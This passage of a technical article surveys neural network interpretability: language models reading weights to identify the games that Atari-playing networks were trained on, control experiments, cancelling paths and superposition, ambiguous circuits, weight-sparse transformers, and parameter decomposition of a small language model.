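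Goworek and colleagues attribute the pattern to training, which changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its input. If no object of a certain kind ever appears in a cell, that input is always zero and its weights stay at their small starting values. The map of norms therefore largely shows where objects appeared during training. In other networks, a search for norms near zero could miss unused inputs, because an input that never played any role can still have a norm well above zero.

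When Goworek and colleagues repeated the test three times for each game, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each gave 12 correct answers out of 12. Results from smaller models vary more between attempts. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 27B correctly identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in one attempt each. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in 38% of 132 attempts, compared with 15% on networks with shuffled weights.

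### Three new games

Knowing where objects appear is not the same as knowing how a game works. To separate the two, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original test:

- In a reversed version of Space Invaders, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its bullets.
- In Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing for one turn.
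- In a shooting game, the agent can't leave the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots.

Astra recovered the layout of the first two games in every run. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game all three times. An earlier version of that network, with much less training, used only six holes. Astra found exactly those six, so it was clearly reading the weights and not just recalling a familiar game.

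But it got most of the mechanics wrong. It described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the action that hits them. It called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs and never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets. On the shooting game, it inferred in only one of the three runs that "up" and "down" must fire at something. Its reasoning was that an agent that never leaves its row would have no other use for these actions.

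The radiotherapy results are similar. First-layer weights can show which inputs a network uses, and a bias can show where a single threshold lies. They show much less about how the network combines its inputs, which an auditor must know to check a rule with several conditions.

### Memory bytes and colour channels

Kundu repeated the test with networks whose inputs are the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory rather than a board. A byte's position in memory doesn't correspond to a place on the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, in four of five attempts for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man.

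The bytes that Claude singled out were almost exactly those with the largest norms, which Kundu had calculated separately. To identify the game from these bytes, Claude mostly relied on published lists of which byte stores the position of the ball or the player. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but couldn't remember a list that matched them. So Claude could tell which inputs mattered, but it needed outside knowledge to tell what they meant. An auditor with a written protocol and named inputs would already know what the inputs mean.

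The number of inputs and outputs can also reveal the task or suggest the wrong one. Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks and added dummy inputs and outputs to give all the networks the same shape. In the first version, that shape happened to match a task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In a second version with a different shape, Claude was right in all seven answers that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. In one correct answer, it argued that a dummy input would still have its starting weights, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and recognised the task from that number.

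Ahmed gave Claude image networks whose input channels are red, green and blue. Two of them had learned from greyscale pictures of Japanese characters, which had the same values in all three channels. Claude noticed this even though the question described the pictures as colour images. Its argument has three steps:

1. The usual starting weights for this kind of layer lie between about −0.192 and 0.192, so the weights on two channels can differ by at most 0.385 at the start.
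2. If the channels are identical, training changes their weights by the same amounts, and the differences stay as they were.
3. No difference in these networks exceeded 0.385. The largest were 0.367 and 0.345.

The conclusion was right, but the evidence for it was weak. Two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also had no difference above 0.383. They had learned so little that nearly all of the first-layer weights in one of them were still in their starting range. A difference above 0.385 would show that the channels were not identical, but finding none doesn't show that they were identical.

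Claude then identified the pictures as MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. It made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It correctly found a feature that responds to green and favours one output, but it called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

### Shuffled, untrained and reordered networks

A correct answer is evidence that the language model read the weights only if it could not have given that answer without them. The controls in these studies test for different ways the model could have answered correctly without the weights.

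| Control | What it changes | What it leaves alone | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled weights | the position of each weight in its layer | the values, the layer sizes and the question | answers based on the question, the layer sizes or the general size of the weights |
| Untrained network | everything that training added | the layer sizes and the question | patterns that the reader would find in any network |
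| Reordered hidden units | the order of the units in the file | every prediction and every norm | answers that depend on this order |
| Reordered outputs | which output stands for which class | accuracy and the groups of similar outputs | names based on a remembered order |

Astra's and Claude's accuracy fell to chance on the shuffled game networks, so their correct answers depended on where the weights were. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed this control. Goworek and colleagues report that it was right about 39% of the original networks and 29% of the shuffled ones. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

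Shuffling all the layers can't show which layer the language model used to describe what the network does, because it also destroys the pattern in the heat maps. An auditor could instead shuffle only the later layers. If the description stays the same, the language model probably based it on the first layer.

In Kundu's experiments, Claude recognised all ten untrained networks, often because it knew the standard range of starting weights. But this does not show that its answers about trained networks come from the weights. When Kundu asked about language models trained on English, on Python code and on Japanese in Latin letters, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs.

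Reordering the hidden units made little difference, with six correct answers out of eight on the Atari networks. Kundu considers this control almost trivial, because Claude reads the weights input by input and reordering doesn't change the set of values leaving each input. Rescaling the units would be a harder test for ReLU networks, because it would change the norms but not the predictions, and a reader that relied on norms would give a different answer.

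Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a common set of images of vehicles and animals. Claude still found the group of outputs that stood for vehicles, but named each one according to the standard order. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

A similar control would work for written rules. An auditor could give the language model a healthy network and a protocol in which one threshold is 3 Gy higher than the network learned. If the language model actually compares the weights with the protocol, it should report a deviation in that rule only. If it reports no deviation, or reports one in the mandible rule instead, its findings on real networks deserve little trust.

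## Why a match to inputs does not explain the hidden layers

If an auditor's rules reproduce all of a network's local weights at every point, the auditor can predict how the score reacts to a small change in any input. But the rules fit every other network with the same outputs equally well, and those networks can have very different hidden layers. This matters for editing the network, making it smaller or repairing one flaw without causing another, because these tasks change individual units.

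### Contributions that cancel

A local weight sums the contributions of all paths from an input to the output that pass only through active units. Multiplying the weight matrices, as in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, adds these contributions together, so the auditor sees only the total.

In the four-region network, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the local weight of x₁ is 0 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 because the paths through the two units contribute +1 and −1. Both units still respond to x₁. If x₁ rises to 4, their sums rise from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3, but the output stays at 2.

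Any z satisfies ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so one can write the same function as a different network with four hidden units:

f = 2·ReLU(x₂) − 2·ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The table compares the path contributions to the weight on x₁ in the two networks.

| Point (x₁, x₂) | Weight on x₁ in both | Paths in the first network | Paths in the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0 | +1 and −1 | none |
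| (1, 3) | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −3) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−3, 1) | 0 | none | −1 and +1 |

A rule that the weight on x₁ is zero whenever x₁ is larger in absolute value than x₂ is correct for both networks. At (3, 1), the zero comes from a cancellation in the first network and from inactive units in the second. At (−3, 1), the causes are reversed. Deleting the last unit in each formula changes the weight on x₁ at (3, 1) from 0 to 1 in the first network but leaves it at 0 in the second. An auditor could not have predicted this difference from the rules.

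### Following single paths

A partial remedy is to report some of the paths separately. Lim and colleagues developed a method for this and illustrate it with their toy network. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the network's score is

(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 1 = 3

where each bracket is the value of one unit in the first hidden layer. The x₂ terms cancel, so the local weights are −2 and 0. The method starts at the output, works backward and scores each unit by how strongly it supports the predicted class. The first unit scores 0.95 and the second 0.27. With two classes the threshold is 0.5, so the method keeps only the path through the first unit. On that path, x₁ has a weight of −1 and x₂ a weight of +1.

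Lim and colleagues also applied the method to VGG-16, an image-recognition network, using ten categories of pictures. For a picture of a fox, a path through one high-level unit picked out the eyes and a path through another picked out the ears. When the network misclassified a mantis as a prison, the path for "prison" led to a part of the background that looked like bars. The researchers then revealed each picture's pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the network recognised it. The paths scored 0.936 out of 1, compared with 0.822 for the plain local weights.

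These explanations are easier to understand partly because they leave out whatever counts against the predicted class. In the toy network, the chosen path gives x₂ a weight of +1, but a small change in x₂ does not affect the score. To predict the effect of a change, an auditor still needs the full sum.

Listing every path is rarely practical. The FICO credit network, with four layers of 40 units, has 40⁴ = 2.56 million paths from each input to the output. Even if only half the units in each layer are on for a given applicant, 160,000 paths contribute to each local weight.

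### Units that carry several features

Knowing the paths would help more if each unit stood for one recognisable thing, but most units in language models don't. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mention superposition as a possible cause in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an idea they take from Elhage and colleagues (2022). In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units, so one unit carries several features and one feature is spread over several units.

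Here is an invented example with three facts about a motor policy, each of which is rarely true: the car is vintage (A), the driver is a beginner (B), and the car is a taxi (C). Each fact is 1 if true and 0 if false. A layer with only two units stores them as

- first unit: A − 0.5·B − 0.5·C
- second unit: 0.87·B − 0.87·C

This layer passes its sums on without ReLU. The next layer can recover the three facts with

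- A: ReLU(first)
- B: ReLU(−0.5·first + 0.87·second)
- C: ReLU(−0.5·first − 0.87·second)

If exactly one fact is true, the next layer gets a 1 for that fact and a 0 for the others. If a beginner drives a vintage car, A and B both come out as one half. This interference does little harm if the facts rarely occur together, and the network needs one fewer unit.

For nearly all policies, an auditor could describe the recovered facts with three perfect rules, one per input, but neither unit has such a rule. The first is high for vintage cars and low for both beginners and taxis, and no unit represents taxis alone. Deleting the second unit would leave vintage cars intact but make beginners indistinguishable from taxis, rather than removing a single fact from the network.

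### Thousands of valid accounts of one network

Researchers who study hidden layers often look for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that can produce some behavior on its own, and then describe what each part of it computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests whether this procedure gives only one answer. The test network, which computes the "exclusive or" of two inputs and has two hidden layers of three units each, is small enough to check every possible circuit.

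Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly on its own. For each circuit, an average of 536 different combinations of logic gates, such as "and" and "or", fitted the values of its units, which gives about 45,500 possible accounts of the computation.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate programs for "exclusive or" and searching for units that behaved like each program's intermediate steps. Units counted as a match only if they kept behaving this way when the researchers replaced the units' values with values from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each program.

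As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had a single circuit with a single reading.

Some of this ambiguity probably comes from the simplicity of the task. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit it. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, but with no clear further drop after four gates. The ambiguity remained in a network trained on real data to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

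An auditor who only wants to predict what the network will do can reasonably accept an explanation that isn't unique, but could use the local weights instead. Someone who plans to edit a unit needs to know which account will predict the result of that edit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify that account, because accounts of nearly the same size can describe entirely different algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests stricter requirements, such as a justification for what an account leaves out.

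### Simplified hidden layers on unfamiliar data

Researchers can also make hidden layers readable by first simplifying their values, but this may remove something that matters only in unusual cases. In their bracket-matching study, Friedman and colleagues show how this happens.

The study used transformers, the usual type of language model. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head compares a list of numbers for the current token, called the query, with a list for each earlier token, called the key. It takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

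The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of brackets nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The researchers then simplified the second layer's keys and queries by keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most.

A simplified model with four directions matched the original on familiar bracket sequences but not on new ones. With eight directions, it still failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original was sometimes correct. The strongest directions seem to encode coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These facts are often enough for familiar sequences, but longer and deeper ones require the exact depth.

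They repeated the test with four-layer models that had learned to predict the next character in Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified models' predictions matched the originals' less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. On repeated words, simplifying this head cut agreement to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Predictions of spaces and common keywords, which depend more on nearby text, showed a smaller gap. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so new data does not always expose the error.

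*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) isolates the cause in a smaller network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly with only the two strongest directions of its hidden values, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance unless at least four directions were kept.

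The strength of a feature in the hidden values is therefore a poor guide to its importance. An auditor who reports R² for rules fitted to hidden values would have the same problem, because R² depends mostly on how well the rules reproduce the features that vary most.

### A network that translates exactly into code

Some networks do consist of rules on the inside. In the study by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra also wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout, number by number and without training. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to turn this network back into a Python program. Both models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

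Each produced a program within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and their average score across 1,000 games was 502.9, exactly the same as the network's.

This result alone shows only that the outputs match perfectly. The evidence about the hidden layers is that Claude and Astra described them the same way, and that their descriptions match the plan Astra gave when it wrote the network. Two units track the ball's direction, four calculate which column it will land in, allowing for bounces, and the second layer moves the paddle to that column. The network has no connection to the bricks. Claude and Astra also translated three other Breakout networks written by language models. Two of these networks played badly, and the programs reproduced their mistakes too.

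Networks from ordinary training look very different.

| | Astra's Breakout network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 815 of 20,486 | nearly all |
| Median size of these weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | below 9 |

Astra's network uses only six of its 32 first-layer units, and its very large weights make the second-layer units act as on/off switches. The network is easy to translate into a program because it began as a program. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no simple program, Astra's networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of every digit reached 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size reached 96.7%.

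The translation shows that a network's hidden layers can follow readable rules, but it gives little evidence about whether those of a trained network do. When Astra read trained game networks, it missed most of the mechanics.

### Rules for attention features

Researchers have developed several ways to find rules inside trained networks, mostly for language models. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write rules that describe the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an older language model with 144 heads.

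The method deals with superposition by first using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a list of hidden values as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and the rules connect features that enter a head to features that leave it. For each feature that leaves the head, the method calculates two scores from the stored weights. One measures how much an earlier token's feature raises the output feature, and the other measures how strongly the current token's feature draws attention to that earlier feature. For each output feature, the method shortlists 100 features of earlier tokens and 100 features of the current token, then ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs.

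The rules come in three types:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token follows another at any distance, such as "If" and later "then".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a third token is present. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address, but the word "twitter" draws attention away and weakens it.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be stronger when the word "games" appears several times.

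Absence rules are easy to miss if you read only the texts that activate a feature most, because those texts lack the suppressing word. The researchers confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding the suppressing word to the start of a text up to four times. The more copies they added, the weaker the feature became.

In the paper's test, around 100 skip-gram rules described most of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less well. The test was also fairly easy, since it compared the 100 texts that activated each feature most strongly with 100 texts that didn't activate it at all. It left out texts with weak or moderate activation, which are harder to classify.

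Describing a network this way takes many rules. The study sampled 100 features from each attention head. At 100 rules per feature, describing this sample alone would take about 1.4 million rules, and they would not cover the feedforward layers between the attention layers. The rules also depend on the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so a different autoencoder could lead to different rules.

### Networks trained with few connections

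An alternative is to train a network that is easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. With so few connections, a unit can't easily mix many features.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other unit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

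The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy the mark's type to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, so that the model can choose between one closing bracket and two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a match on familiar data, because the researchers used their account of the hidden layers to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

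Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. Some units in the circuits still represent several features, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

A sparse model also doesn't explain the network an auditor already has. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between their hidden values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble the signal for a single one and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to print a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on colons at the end of a line, had a weaker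 effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many individual stored weights have a readable rule. They set each sampled weight to zero in turn and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places. To pass, a function could apply to no more than half the text. Restoring the weight only where the function applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%.

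| Model | Weights with a rule, on the text used to write it | Weights with a rule, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer only to non-zero weights. In the ordinary models, about one weight in eight seems to have a rule on the original text, but almost none of these rules hold up on new text. In the sparse models, close to half do. For example, one unit in the Python model responds mainly to numbers. It has nine non-zero incoming weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

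These rules describe when a weight matters but, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, not what it contributes to the calculation. The rules may also undercount the readable weights, since their functions use only the tokens themselves and can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

### Splitting stored weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network and splits its weights into pieces that each do one job. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) writes the output of a weight matrix as

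Σ g·(v·h)·u

where h is the list of values entering the matrix and the sum runs over all the pieces. Each piece has a direction v that it reads from h, a direction u that it writes to the next step, and a number g that is above zero only when the piece matters for the current token. A piece can read from and write to many units at once, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition.

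Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, find the pieces by training them to meet several conditions:

1. The pieces add up to the original weight matrix, apart from a small remainder.
2. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty keeps the number of necessary pieces low.
3. The model's predictions should stay the same when one weakens the unnecessary pieces, in any combination.
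4. Another penalty discourages pieces that are necessary for many different tokens, since such a piece may combine several jobs.

The third condition deals with cancellation. Suppose two pieces add +1 and −1 to the output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as necessary. A local weight would show only their sum, which is zero.

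Testing every combination is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues weaken the unnecessary pieces by random amounts and also search for the combination that does the most damage. Earlier versions of the method, from 2025, recovered known mechanisms in toy models but had not been applied to a full language model.

The new version split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 were necessary for a given token. Many have a recognisable role. For example, two pieces in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". Pieces in the attention layers often span several heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of what a piece does. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model chooses between words such as "his" and "her", and changed its predictions about emotions by manually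 editing pieces. But some pieces still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the value they read was positive or negative.

The next table shows the model's loss when it predicts text with different pieces, where lower is better. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the model was equally good.

| Pieces | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
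| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with a necessity above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the necessary pieces, the model performs like a version of itself from 12% of the way through training, so an explanation based on those pieces leaves out much of what the model learned after that point.

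The search for damaging combinations is a harder test. After 20 steps, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a scale where zero means identical. After 160 steps the difference was 25.3, so the pieces rated unnecessary could still ruin the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every attack. Still, someone who edits several pieces at once can't assume pieces rated unnecessary are safe to change.
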